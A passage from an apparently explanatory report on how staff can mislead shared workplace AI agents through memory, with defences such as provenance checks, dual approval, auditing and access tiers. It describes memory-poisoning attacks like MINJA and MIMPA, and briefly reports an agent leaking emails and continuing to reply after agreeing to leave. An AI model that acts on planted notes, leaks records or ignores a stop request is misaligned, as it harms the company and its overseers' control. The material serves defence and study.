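Another had the model judge each memory at recall, without seeing the question or the original conversation. The model removed only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but 15% of questions lost at least one memory. A reviewer examined 50 of the removals, and Bhowmik settled a few doubtful cases. Only two of the 50 proved justified, and 26 had removed something relevant to the question.

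None of the defences measurably reduced accuracy, although the tests could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Average accuracy can also stay high when a payments agent loses the information it most needs, such as a note that someone had already tried to impersonate the supplier. Bhowmik suggests giving the model the question and the original message, which uses more tokens.

#### Independent confirmation

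Requiring two sources to agree would stop a lone employee from corrupting the agent's memory, provided the sources are independent. The employee, their manager and an attached invoice might all repeat an account number from the same fraudulent email. Software should therefore count the number's separate origins rather than the people who repeated it, which again depends on good provenance records. Louck's system accepts only confirmation from separate trusted sources, such as an internal register and a bank, and ignores repeated copies. The drawback is that the agent cannot act on true information that only one person has.

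### Before the agent pays

A check just before an action can work even if the agent has already saved and recalled a false note. Louck's system would handle Friday's payment as follows:

1. It takes the account number in the proposed payment and looks for untrusted notes that led the agent to use it. If there are none, it allows the payment.
2. If there are some, it allows the payment only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the number.
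3. Without that confirmation, the user can authorise this one payment. The authorisation covers a specific account and amount, works once, and becomes invalid if either changes.
4. Otherwise, it refuses.

In Louck's tests on eight leading models, this design stopped every attack and allowed all legitimate actions. Other defences let through as many as 68% of the attacks that used laundering. Louck designed both the defence and the benchmark, and the guarantee depends on the system labelling every source correctly.

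The protection also depends on how the company classifies its own staff. Louck's threat model treats a message from another user as potentially hostile, so the system could block Monday's note if a colleague requested the payment on Friday. If the employee who wrote the note requested the payment, the account number would come from the user and pass the first step. Even if the system stopped the payment, that employee could authorise it. Clark and Wilson's separation of duties closes this gap by requiring someone else to approve the change.

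It is simpler to have the payments software accept account numbers only from the supplier register. When Monday's message arrives, the agent can request a change to the register but cannot make it. Someone in accounts calls the supplier on a phone number already on file, since a fraudster could answer a number supplied with the request. A second person then approves the new details. If the check isn't finished by Friday, the payment is held until it is.

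This arrangement protects the payment whether the employee is dishonest or mistaken, without anyone having to work out which. It slows genuine changes, so some suppliers will be paid late. It fails if the register is already wrong or if the people running the procedure make a mistake or collude. It also doesn't cover other ways of paying, so the agent might tell a colleague that the bank details have changed, and the colleague might enter the new number by hand in the company's online banking. Louck's system has the same limit, because it checks actions but lets the agent repeat untrusted information as long as it shows the source.

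Much of what staff tell an agent cannot be checked against an official record. A company can look up an account number in a register, but not which supplier is more reliable or which customers deserve the fastest reply. For those questions, it has to rely on the weaker defences earlier in the process.

### After a false note has done harm

#### Reviewing past conversations

Ahn and Chang tested an AI auditor against MIMPA, the attack in which a malicious agent plants a false claim while helping its team answer an earlier question. The auditor, GPT-5.4 mini, read the discussions after the team had finished and scored each for suspicious behaviour. They counted an attack as stopped if the auditor flagged any of the three discussions chosen for planting or the later one the attacker wanted to influence. The table shows the results for the simple memory, with GPT-5.4 nano running the team.

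| Questions | Attack success without auditor | Attack success with auditor | Runs flagged at planting | Runs flagged at the final question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 32.5% | 15.7% | 27.7% | 51.8% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 79.5% | 45.8% | 33.7% | 21.7% |
| Medical questions (MedMCQA) | 79.1% | 67.2% | 3.0% | 19.4% |

The auditor did best on exam questions, where the other agents could work out the answer and the false claim visibly conflicted with their reasoning. It rarely noticed planted medical claims, which required specialist knowledge to recognise. A supplier's account number is like the medical case, because an agent cannot work out the right one by reasoning.

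The reductions also overstate the protection a payments agent would get. The table counts a flag on the final discussion as a success, but in the example that flag would come after the payment. Ahn and Chang ran the auditor only on attacked runs, so they didn't measure how often it would accuse honest participants.

#### Tracing and undoing the change

Suppose the company had none of these checks and paid the wrong account on Friday. The supplier complains two weeks later. An investigator then needs a log linking the payment to the note and the note to Monday's message. Louck's system links its log entries mathematically so that later changes can be detected. Clark and Wilson's model similarly requires a log that can only be added to. Such a log cannot prevent the payment, and it can record a lot about what employees say at work.

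If the company keeps dated copies of the memory, the investigator can compare Sunday's copy with Tuesday's and see what changed. This works well for finding a new note that contains an account number, but it would miss a change to a linked document, such as the constitution in *Agents of Chaos*. It may also produce a long list of harmless changes if the agent regularly rewrites its notes.

Restoring Sunday's copy would remove the false note along with everything useful the agent had learned since. The company could instead delete only Monday's note and everything derived from it, which might include a summary of recent supplier changes and a record of Friday's payment as a successful job. It can do this only if the memory system recorded those connections when it saved each entry. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites a survey of memory security which concludes that defences "cannot be retrofitted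 at retrieval or execution time alone" and need provenance and version records from the moment an entry is stored.

Neither repair brings back the £18,000, so the company would still have to ask its bank to try to recover it. It would also have to look for other payments to the same account, since the agent may have used the note more than once in those two weeks.

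## Insider-threat controls applied to conversation

Even a company that protects its agent's memory must decide how far to trust the people who talk to the agent. Banks and nuclear facilities have faced a similar decision for decades, because some of their staff could do serious harm with access they need for their jobs. Their controls limit what one person can do alone, record who did what, and end people's access when they leave.

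Three US documents set out much of this practice. The CERT guide by Gardner and colleagues recommends 22 practices covering employment from hiring to dismissal. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* lists controls with blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as which actions need two approvals. CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* is for the security and human resources staff who run insider-threat programmes.

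### What official guidance covers

No official guidance from 2025 or 2026 appears to explain how to stop staff from gradually changing an agent by talking to it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) comes closest to applying insider-threat controls to conversation. This joint guidance describes an insider asking a patching agent to clean up the firewall logs. It recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it, and letting the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval. These measures would stop the deletion in that scenario. The guidance also recommends monitoring the agent's use of memory and checking its goals against an approved baseline, but it does not discuss an employee who teaches the agent a bad habit. It advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive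 tasks, which would rule out a payments agent.

Other recent guidance addresses different problems. *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks* (Infosecurity Magazine) covers CISA's January 2026 advice on building insider-risk teams from security, legal, human resources and operations staff. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices from NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency for incidents in which the agent itself goes wrong. *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* (Geller, 2026) covers CISA's December 2026 advice on hackers who use AI agents.

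Much of the press treats the agent as the insider. Schuett (2026) takes this view in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, written after OpenAI's accidental intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The view fits an agent that exceeds its limits, but it can distract from an agent that does exactly what a colleague taught it.

### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, a bank teller can accept a deposit but cannot change the interest rate on a loan, and an office cleaner's pass at a nuclear facility doesn't open the fuel store. NIST applies the same principle to software that acts on a user's behalf.

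Permission to talk to an agent is hard to limit because it combines several powers. An employee can use the same text box to ask a question, correct an answer or give the agent a rule to follow with everyone. A company could let all staff ask questions, fewer add shared notes, and fewer still change procedures. Enforcing these limits when the agent tries to save something would be easier than working out what each message is meant to do.

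NIST also has a control that prevents chosen software from running with more privileges than the person using it. This would largely solve the confused-deputy problem, since an agent working for a junior employee could delete only the files that employee could delete. The control does much less to prevent influence through the agent's memory. When the purchaser's note about approvals affects a payment, the request comes from a finance colleague who is allowed to make payments, so checking that colleague's privileges would not reveal a problem.

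### Separation of duties

In many banks, the employee who adds a new payee cannot also release a payment to it, so a dishonest employee would need an accomplice or a careless colleague. NIST recommends the same separation for security staff, so that the people who control access do not also run the audits.

A shared agent can weaken this separation without changing anyone's permissions. Suppose purchasing staff use an agent to prepare supplier records, and accounts staff ask the same agent whether the records look right. Two people still sign, but both rely on the agent's memory, so one false note can affect both steps. To keep the steps separate, accounts staff need to check the records with a source purchasing staff cannot influence, for example by calling the supplier on a known number.

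A second agent may not be independent enough to check the first. In Anthropic's office shop, the AI manager overseeing the agent Claudius seems to have had many of the same blind spots as Claudius. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents separate roles, such as one that reads information and another that acts on it. This limits what each agent can do, but the agent that reads can still pass a false statement to the agent that acts.

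### Two-person approval of lasting changes

Nuclear facilities use a two-person rule for their most dangerous material. Two authorised people must be present, and each must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Banks often require a second employee to release a large transfer. NIST calls this dual authorisation and describes it as a way to reduce insider risk.

Having a second person approve everything staff say to an agent would be impractical, but having them approve only lasting changes is more realistic. Suppose the purchaser says that invoices under £500 need no second approval. The agent could discuss the idea in that conversation but not save it as a rule. The software would send the head of accounts the proposed wording, the rule it would replace and a list of the channels it would affect. If the head of accounts approved the change, the software would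 store both people's names with the new rule.

Requiring approval for changes transfers well to conversation because the agent saves a rule at a definite moment, and the text is usually short. The reviewers' workload depends on how many changes need approval. If 50 employees each prompt the agent to save two notes a day, and each note takes a minute to check, reviewers would spend 100 minutes a day. If only one note in 20 changes a procedure, a permission or a rule about money, checking just those would take five minutes.

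The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* explains that two people are much less likely to collude than one person is to misbehave alone. In a company where 5 of 10,000 employees act in bad faith, a dishonest employee assigned a random approver would have about a 0.04% chance of getting another dishonest employee. But an employee who can choose the approver may pick a friend, or someone who never reads the requests. The software should therefore choose the approver from the people with authority over the subject, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. If a small team has only one such person, the Missouri guideline recommends compensating measures such as more auditing.

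Dual authorisation can also be too slow. NIST advises organisations to consider its risks where safety depends on an immediate response. If someone warns the agent that a fraudster has taken over a supplier's email account, the agent should hold payments to that supplier at once. A company could let one person add a temporary restriction but require two to relax a rule. The restriction should expire unless someone confirms it, because a malicious employee could otherwise use false warnings to block a rival's supplier.

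An approver who shares the purchaser's mistaken belief will approve the wrong rule in good faith. Approvers may also miss influence that comes from many harmless remarks, because no single remark proposes a change.

### Logs and unusual behaviour

A bank's records show who entered a payment, who released it and when. Logging also works well for conversation because a message is already text with a sender and a time. Connecting the message to a payment made weeks later is harder and requires the memory records described earlier.

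An agent that acts through its own account resembles an account that several employees share, and NIST advises organisations to consider the loss of accountability before they allow shared accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that logs of actions under a trusted agent's identity can look legitimate and delay detection. They recommend running agents where they cannot write to logs. By the same reasoning, whoever manages the agent's memory should not be able to edit the record of changes to that memory.

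Methods that detect theft by the volume of data taken are poor at detecting attempts to influence an agent through conversation. If a bank employee who usually opens 30 customer records a day downloads 40,000, software can raise an alarm without interpreting the records. But to influence an agent, an employee may need to send only one message of about 50 characters, such as "This supplier's invoices need no second approval". Volume is an imperfect signal even for theft, since Gardner and colleagues' data include 42 incidents in which insiders passed on information verbally.

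Gardner and colleagues also recommend establishing a baseline of normal behaviour for staff and networks. An employee who is slowly biasing an agent may stay well within that baseline, working at the usual hours and sending the usual number of messages. The subject of the messages might be more informative. If a warehouse employee starts telling the agent about payment limits, the software would have good reason to ask the accounts team for confirmation. The employee may simply be passing on an announcement from accounts, so the mismatch between their job and the subject is a poor reason to suspect them.

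### When an employee leaves or changes jobs

When an employee leaves, a bank cancels their passwords and building pass so they can no longer reach its money or records. NIST's control for departures also covers recovering property, holding an exit interview and keeping the organisation's access to information the person controlled. NIST suggests that organisations sometimes consider disabling an account before telling its owner about their dismissal.

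These steps prevent new messages but leave the agent's existing notes in place. In Claude Tag, for example, deactivating an employee's Slack account does not delete the notes that came from them. If a model has been trained on the employee's ratings, the company has no separate entry to delete.

The company could list the agent's notes that came from the employee and give each one a new owner. Deleting them all would usually be a mistake, since most are probably useful and some may be recorded nowhere else. A fact, such as a supplier's delivery schedule, needs checking only if it matters and may have changed. A rule that the employee had the authority to make can stay in force until a successor changes it. The company should delete any exception that the employee had no authority to grant, and a personal arrangement such as "ask me before disputing an invoice" needs to name someone else.

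The review should also cover things outside the agent's memory. A note may link to a document that the former employee can still edit from a personal account, as the researcher in *Agents of Chaos* could edit Ash's constitution. The employee may also have set up recurring tasks that nobody else knows about. The exit interview is a convenient time to ask about these.

People who change jobs within the company are easier to overlook because they keep their logins. NIST recommends reviewing whether a transferred employee still needs their existing access. Someone who moves from accounts to sales may remain in the accounts channel and keep teaching its agent, although they no longer have authority over invoices and may now gain from looser credit rules. Removing them from the channel prevents this without casting doubt on the notes they left while working in accounts.

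Departures often feature in known insider incidents. Gardner and colleagues list termination as a stressor in 375 incidents, resignation in 245 and an internal move in 55. These counts cannot show how risky a typical departure is, because they leave out everyone who left without causing harm. SecureWorld reports that CISA's revised guide adds advice on involuntary and contentious departures. A company could require a second person to confirm any lasting note that an employee working out their notice gives an agent. Applying this rule to everyone who leaves would avoid singling anyone out, but the rule would still miss notes someone planted before resigning.

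### Why most alerts would be wrong

Some companies might want software that reads what staff tell their agents and identifies the dishonest ones. Suppose that 5 of a company's 10,000 employees act in bad faith. A monitor catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, which would be an impressive performance given how innocent a harmful message can look. The share of flagged employees who are acting in bad faith is:

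(5 × 0.8) / (5 × 0.8 + 9,995 × 0.01) = 4 / 104 ≈ 4%

The monitor raises about 104 alerts, 100 of them about honest people, and misses one of the five dishonest employees. The main problem is that dishonest employees are so rare that even a small error rate among the honest majority produces many more false alerts than true ones.

The table shows how the result changes with the false-alarm rate and with what the monitor looks for, at an assumed detection rate of 80%.

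| What the monitor looks for | Real cases in 10,000 | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees acting in bad faith | 5 | 1% | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Employees acting in bad faith | 5 | 0.1% | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| Employees acting in bad faith | 5 | 0.04% | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Notes that are wrong | 200 | 1% | 160 | 98 | 62% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.04%, 25 times lower than in the first row, half the alerts would be wrong. Running the monitor more often would produce more false alerts. If it checked everyone monthly and its errors were independent each month, it would wrongly flag more than 1,100 honest employees at least once in a year. In practice, it might flag the same people repeatedly because their jobs are unusual, which would affect fewer employees but be much harder on them.

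An alert of this kind cannot justify an automatic accusation or suspension. NIST has a control for disabling the accounts of high-risk individuals, but it applies only when there is "reliable evidence" that they intend harm or that adversaries will use them to cause it. A 4% chance falls far short of that. A manager who sees only a name and a warning may not realise how weak the evidence is.

A second check can help if its errors are independent of those of the first. Of the 104 flagged employees, a second test with the same error rates would again flag about three of the four dishonest ones and one of the 100 honest ones, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining alerts would be correct. A second language model reading the same messages would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. Calling a supplier to confirm its bank details is a more independent check because it relies on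 different evidence.

The last row of the table suggests that monitoring would be better used to look for wrong notes, because honest mistakes are likely to be much more common than sabotage. A false alert would also do less harm, because the company could hold the note until someone checked it, without accusing anyone. The 200 is only an illustration, and the tests of memory filters suggest that 80% would be hard to reach for plain false statements.

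### Whether insider-threat programmes work

The evidence that insider-threat programmes prevent harm is weak. Gardner and colleagues describe their recommendations as evidence-based, and their collection of incidents is useful for learning how insiders have acted. For example, the most common method of sabotage was modifying critical data, with 135 incidents, compared with 91 for deleting it. But a collection of incidents cannot show how many a programme would have prevented. Estimating that would require comparing similar organisations with and without a programme, or the same organisation before and after it started one. A simple comparison could still mislead, because an organisation with a good programme may record more incidents only because it detects more of them.

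Two surveys suggest that insider incidents are common, but they have a different weakness, because their figures don't show whether programmes made incidents rarer or less costly. Gardner and colleagues cite a 2019 Ponemon Institute survey in which 60% of organisations had at least 20 insider incidents a year. SecureWorld mentions more recent industry research in which 77% of organisations had lost data through insiders in the previous 18 months.

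Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that insider-risk management has sometimes gone wrong. They are certain that a deliberate approach like theirs could have prevented nearly all of those failures, but they offer no test of this. They also accept that "not all insiders can be stopped" and advise organisations to prepare to keep operating after an incident. A company with a shared agent would therefore need to be able to find and undo a bad change even if it never learns who was responsible.

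### The costs of monitoring staff

NIST warns that monitoring accounts for unusual use can reveal previously unknown information about people, and tells organisations to assess the privacy risks. Conversations with an agent can reveal far more than login times. An employee might ask an agent to reword an email about a medical appointment or to help prepare a complaint about a manager.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what a company may do with such records. Organisations must collect personal data for specified purposes, collect no more than those purposes require, and keep it no longer than necessary. Gardner and colleagues point out that the limit on purposes can restrict the use of data that another part of the organisation collected for its own reasons. A company that keeps conversations so that its agent can function may therefore need a separate justification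 for searching them for signs of disloyalty. Automatic suspension faces another obstacle, because the GDPR generally restricts decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement if they seriously affect a person.

US privacy rules vary by state and type of data, so Gardner and colleagues advise companies to consult their lawyers and, if they operate in several places, to consider separate rules for each. US federal law also protects most private-sector employees when they discuss pay and working conditions with one another. Gardner and colleagues list disgruntlement, which appeared in 57 incidents, among the most common warning signs, but a monitor that looked for it in shared channels would also flag people with legitimate complaints.

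Monitoring can also make the agent less accurate. Suppose an employee realises they gave the agent last year's price list. If they expect a correction to trigger an investigation, they may say nothing. Colleagues who see a mistake may also stay silent if correcting the agent could look like tampering. The company would then lose accurate notes and corrections, which are among its best protections against false ones.

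Distrust can spread beyond the agent. Mika Aalto of the training company Hoxhunt, one of the security executives SecureWorld interviewed, argues that "fear-based monitoring" and punitive compliance training have failed to change behaviour. Aalto compares finding insider threats to looking for "needles in boxes of needles", because nearly everyone being monitored is authorised and doing their job. Hoxhunt sells an alternative, so this opinion is not independent evidence, but the comparison fits the base-rate calculation.

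### Fair treatment and safe reporting

Supportive measures avoid much of the base-rate problem because the company applies them to everyone and does not have to identify the dishonest few. Gardner and colleagues recommend using positive incentives to align employees' interests with the organisation's, dealing early with problems at work, and organising tasks to reduce stress and mistakes.

Research at their institute, begun in 2016, examined whether insider incidents were less frequent where employees felt supported, engaged and connected at work. It found that insider misbehaviour was less common where employees felt more supported. This correlation is encouraging but does not prove that support prevents misbehaviour. An organisation may become stricter after several incidents, which could make its staff feel less supported, and good management might both increase support and reduce incidents.

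The case for support is stronger for mistakes because it depends less on changing anyone's motives. An employee who misleads an agent by accident has good reason to correct the mistake if doing so is easy and safe. The company could add a button labelled "I may have taught the agent something wrong", which would hold the note and alert whoever is responsible for the subject. Managers would have to treat these reports as routine. The company could follow the example of US aviation, where pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty.

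An employee who reports that a manager has secretly instructed the agent needs a confidential way to reach someone outside the manager's control who can inspect the agent's memory and suspend the instruction. Whoever handles the report should also limit access to the logs, since a manager who could search them might work out who had complained.

Fair treatment is unlikely to deter someone who took the job to commit fraud. A company that offers all this support would still need a second person to approve new bank details. Employees may resent that check less if it applies equally to everyone, including their managers.

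## Who should be permitted to talk to a high-stakes agent

Even a company that treats all its employees fairly has to decide who may talk to its agent and what each person may change. This decision hardly matters for an agent that books meeting rooms, but it matters much more when a mistake could harm a patient or lose a large sum of money.

### What makes an agent high-stakes

The stakes depend on what an agent can do, so the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. The relevant factors are reversibility (how completely and quickly someone can undo what the agent has done), scale (how much harm one action can do), and reach (how many people, systems and later decisions the agent affects).

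*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) used similar criteria to choose which industries AI companies could learn from. It focused on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides because the harm they can do resembles the potential harm from AI in velocity, scale and irreversibility. Velocity matters for workplace agents too, since a fast agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone looks.

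A hospital records assistant finds and summarises patients' records for doctors and nurses, and drafts new entries. Correcting a wrong allergy entry takes seconds, but nobody can undo the effects of a drug the patient has already taken. The payments agent described earlier can lose £18,000 in one transfer, and the bank may not recover it. An AI company's internal research agent writes code and runs experiments for the company's next models. Most of its errors are easy to fix, but a flaw that gets into a new model could reach everyone who uses it.

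A company can sometimes lower the stakes instead of restricting access. If the payments agent could only draft payments, and someone in accounts checked each one against the supplier register before sending it, many more people could safely talk to the agent.

### Seven permissions in one text box

Permission to talk to an agent usually includes several permissions that a company might want to grant separately. The table lists seven of them for the payments agent.

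| Permission | Example | How long the effect can last |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "When will we pay this supplier?" | One answer |
| Supply information | "Only half of this order arrived." | One conversation, or longer if the agent saves it |
| Give instructions | "Pay this invoice today." | As long as the consequences of the action |
| Rate answers | A thumbs-down on a payment report | No effect on the agent, or an effect on later models if a developer trains on it |
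| Write lasting memory | "Remember that this supplier invoices twice a month." | Until someone deletes the note |
| Change settings | Raising the agent's payment limit | Until someone changes it back |
| Stop it | Pausing all payments | Until someone restarts it |

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, similarly distinguish the parts of an AI model that someone can reach, such as its weights or outputs, from what that person may do with them. They warn that the kinds of access may overlap, because a user can sometimes learn about one part of a model through access to another. Kinds of access through conversation can overlap in the same way.

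#### Asking and informing

A question can contain a claim, as in "Now that this supplier doesn't need a second approval, when will we pay it?" The MINJA attack planted false records using queries alone. Software can't reliably tell from the wording whether someone is asking or informing, but it can prevent some people's sessions from writing to memory or taking actions. The claim could then affect the answer to that question but nothing later.

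Merely asking an agent questions can expose confidential information, as when the agent Ash handed over emails in *Agents of Chaos*. A company that lets many people ask therefore needs to limit each answer to records the person asking is allowed to see.

#### Informing and instructing

The hardest permissions to separate are informing the agent and instructing it. "This invoice is a week overdue" is a statement of fact, but a helpful agent may take it as a request to pay. The company can set its payments software to accept requests only from people authorized to make payments. A warehouse worker could then tell the agent about an invoice without being able to trigger the payment.

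An accountant might still write, "Go ahead with what the warehouse suggested." If the accountant has read the suggestion, someone with authority has adopted it, which is how offices normally work. If the accountant hasn't read it, the warehouse worker has in effect given the instruction.

#### Memory, settings and ratings

Lasting memory is easier to control, because the software can hold a warehouse worker's proposed note for the accounts team while the agent uses the same remark in the current conversation. Settings are also easy to separate from chat if people can change them only on a page with its own login. In OpenClaw, the agent can edit its own instruction files on request, so permission to chat could amount to permission to change settings.

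A rating can serve as an error report without becoming training data. A company could let everyone send a thumbs-down to the person responsible for the subject, and train its model only on ratings that someone has reviewed.

#### Stopping

An organization can grant the right to stop an agent separately from all other rights over it, but stopping the agent shouldn't depend on the model's agreement. The agent Ash, for example, agreed to leave a server but kept replying. A control that cuts off the agent's access to its tools would work regardless of what the model wrote.

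The person who stops an agent does not need permission to restart it. The company also has to decide how the agent should stop, since halting halfway through a batch of payments could leave some suppliers unpaid and the records wrong. A safe stop might let the agent finish recording the current payment and prevent it from starting another.

### What Claude Tag lets different people do

With Claude Tag, anyone in a Slack channel where Claude is present can give it tasks by default, even without a Claude account. An Owner can restrict this to people in the company's Claude organisation or, on the Enterprise plan, to people whose role permits it.

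The role restriction is easy to set up incorrectly because every built-in role allows access to Claude, and a person with several roles has access if any one of them allows it. To exclude the warehouse team, an administrator has to give its members a custom role without that permission, then check that they don't get it through another group.

As of December 2026, Anthropic offered no way to list which people may use Claude in a particular channel. A company can get a similar result by creating a private channel for payments and inviting only the accounts team, but then nobody else can ask about payments there or see what the team tells Claude.

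According to the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*, ordinary channel members could change Claude's notes, schedule recurring jobs and, by default, change its instructions. They could normally also remove Claude from the channel. By December, Anthropic had added ways to delegate administration, but most of what happens inside a channel was still open to its members. Claude Tag therefore separates permission to change settings from permission to talk to Claude fairly well, but people who can ask Claude for something can mostly also change its instructions and write to its memory.

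#### People the restriction excludes

In July, Anthropic withheld the text of excluded people's thread replies from Claude, but by December Claude could read it as context. If an excluded warehouse worker mentions that an order never arrived, Claude can now consider that when an accountant asks about the payment. The change also lets an excluded purchaser mislead Claude about the approval rule.

Under the "Channel only" setting, guests from outside the company can ask Claude questions, have it use the channel's tools and change the channel's notes. They can't approve a request for permission, or restart, mute or stop a session. A contractor who saw Claude acting on a wrong note could correct the note but couldn't stop the work under way.

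This arrangement makes some sense, because a company may not want outsiders interrupting its work. But a false note can last months longer than an interruption. Since July, Anthropic has also let companies turn Claude on in channels they share with another company, where the other company's staff can change the channel's notes too. This option is off by default.

#### Stopping Claude and changing its setup

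Channel members can ask Claude to stay quiet in a thread, or use a Slack command to remove it from the channel. Removal deletes no data, and adding Claude back restores the channel's memory, so a mistaken removal is easy to undo. However, another member can add Claude back straight away. Only an Owner or a member with Claude Tag administration rights can keep it out despite new invitations. When Claude works through one person's own connected accounts, only that person sees the button that stops the task, according to *Claude Tag*, a set of notes on the product.

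Enterprise customers can appoint channel managers, who choose the default model, manage credentials and edit the instructions for their channels. An audit log records which settings a manager changed, but not the values they entered. An investigator could use the log to learn that a manager edited the payments channel's instructions on Tuesday, but would need another source for the new wording.

### Why Anthropic ties permissions to the channel

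Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* gives two reasons for attaching an agent's access to a channel instead of a person. Agents increasingly schedule their own tasks and respond to events after the person who made the request has logged off. Several people may also direct an agent at once. If three engineers and a product manager are fixing a fault together, no single person's permissions will always be right.

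Giving Claude its own accounts keeps employees' personal credentials out of shared work, so nobody can use a channel to get into a colleague's private documents. It also lets an administrator end Claude's access everywhere by revoking one identity.

Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that someone may be able to do more through Claude than they can directly. A channel member without access to a code repository can have Claude read it if the channel's profile allows. This resembles the confused-deputy problem, although here an administrator has chosen the agent's access and may have intended everyone in the channel to share it.

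Anthropic suggests that administrators can limit Claude's access in a channel to that of the channel's least-privileged member. In a channel with twelve accountants and a trainee, Claude could then do only what the trainee may do. The accountants would have to accept a less useful agent or move to a channel without the trainee. Anthropic also reports that teams benefit most when they give Claude broad access from the start, because it can combine information from several systems. The two pieces of advice conflict in any channel whose members have very different permissions.

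Anthropic plans to add user-level checks for organisations with more complex clearance rules. Claude would then act only if both the channel's profile and the requester's permissions allowed the action. Anthropic also plans to let a user approve one sensitive action without permanently widening what Claude can do.

The first of these would stop the trainee from making a payment through Claude. But a false note from the trainee could still influence a payment that an accountant requests, because the accountant would pass both checks. To prevent that, Anthropic would also have to check who may write each kind of note.

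### The case for narrow access

Anyone who can change an agent might mislead it, deliberately or by accident, and a thief might take over their account. At The Wall Street Journal, the shopkeeping agent Claudius gave everything away only after the newspaper opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. The journalists were trying to break it, so although the trial shows that wide access creates many more opportunities to mislead an agent, it doesn't show how often ordinary staff would use them.

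Narrow access also makes responsibility clearer. If five people can change how an agent handles payments, a company can choose people with authority over payments, train them, and ask them what happened when something goes wrong. With 500 people, each may reasonably assume someone else is checking the notes.

Some information is also too sensitive for many people to ask about. A hospital can't let every employee question its assistant about every patient, even if they might notice mistakes.

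### The case for wide access

People outside a small group may know things the group doesn't. Anthropic's shop avoided an illegal onion contract because an employee outside the deal knew about an obscure law. In a company with a payments agent, the accounts team knows the approval rules, but the warehouse staff know whether the goods arrived.

Suppose each person who sees a wrong answer has a 10% chance of recognising it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is:

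P(someone notices) = 1 − 0.9^*n*

This gives 41% for five people, 88% for 20 and more than 99% for 50. In practice, colleagues' mistakes overlap, especially if they all learned the wrong rule from the agent. Adding ten people from another department may therefore help more than adding ten from the same one.

Wide access also lets people object to decisions that affect them. When a salesperson quietly changes how an agent divides new leads, as in the earlier example, colleagues can challenge the change only if they can find out about it. They have a reasonable claim to know even if the change is good for the company.

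None of the experiments described here compared the same agent with narrow and wide access while keeping other conditions equal. Kembery and colleagues report a similar shortage of evidence about access to AI models, where decisions often rest on theoretical risks and benefits. They warn that loose access can increase misuse, while tight access can concentrate power or hold back safety research.

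### A small group working unseen

Narrow access protects an agent from most of the staff but not from the few people who have access. If only three managers can talk to an agent that assigns shifts, they can teach it to favour their friends, and nobody else will see the conversation. A small group may also find it easier to agree to hide something.

Stix and colleagues examine a much larger version of this problem in their study of internal deployment, in which an AI company makes a system available only within its own organisation. They worry that a company could use its most advanced system to speed up its AI research, then use the resulting systems to speed it up further. The company might gain great economic and political power while outsiders knew little about what its systems could do.

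Apollo Research warns in its summary of *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that, without internal checks, a small group or even one person could use advanced AI systems to carry out a coup. This scenario assumes AI far more powerful than a payments agent needs to be, but the same weakness can exist on a smaller scale wherever only the people who direct an agent can see how they direct it.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that employees may misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, and that society probably doesn't want a few people deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems. Testing a model just before its public release would come too late to prevent misuse inside the company.

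Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access based on necessity and, potentially, security clearance. They would add a technical team to supervise internal use and a board to oversee decisions about it. METR recommends better internal monitoring, more openness about company policies and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Neither organisation proposes letting everyone direct the system. Their concern about concentrated power therefore supports letting more people scrutinise the few who direct it, rather than letting more people give instructions.

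### Wide rights to ask and stop, narrow rights to change

A company can combine the two approaches by letting many people ask questions, report errors and pause the agent, while only a few change its memory and settings. A simple calculation illustrates the possible benefit:

days of exposure per year = bad changes per year × average days before someone notices

Suppose a company has 200 employees, and each person who can change the agent makes one bad lasting change every four years. Someone notices a bad change after two days if all 200 employees can question the agent, and after 30 days if only ten can. For simplicity, assume the company fixes each bad change as soon as someone notices it.

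| Arrangement | Bad changes per year | Days before someone notices | Days of exposure per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 can ask and change | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Only ten can ask or change | 2.5 | 30 | 75 |
| All 200 can ask, but only ten can change | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |

These figures are invented, and the first two rows would change places if the small group took 45 days to notice a problem. The third arrangement is best whenever fewer editors make fewer bad changes and more observers notice them sooner. Its advantage shrinks if reports wait in a queue. For example, if the ten editors took a week to act on each report, exposure would rise from 5 days to 22.5.

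The calculation leaves out bad changes the editors make on purpose. Someone who controls an agent's instructions could tell it to mislead colleagues about how it assigns shifts. Questioning the agent is therefore a weak check on the people who control it. Some people outside the group need to read its instructions, notes and record of changes without going through the agent.

If many employees can pause payments, some could do so out of spite or because of a misunderstanding. The company could record who used the button, limit each pause to one payment or a short time, and let accounts staff lift it. At 8% annual interest, holding an £18,000 payment for a day costs about £4. A needless pause therefore costs much less than a fraudulent payment, although a supplier who needs the money that day could suffer more.

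### What EU law requires

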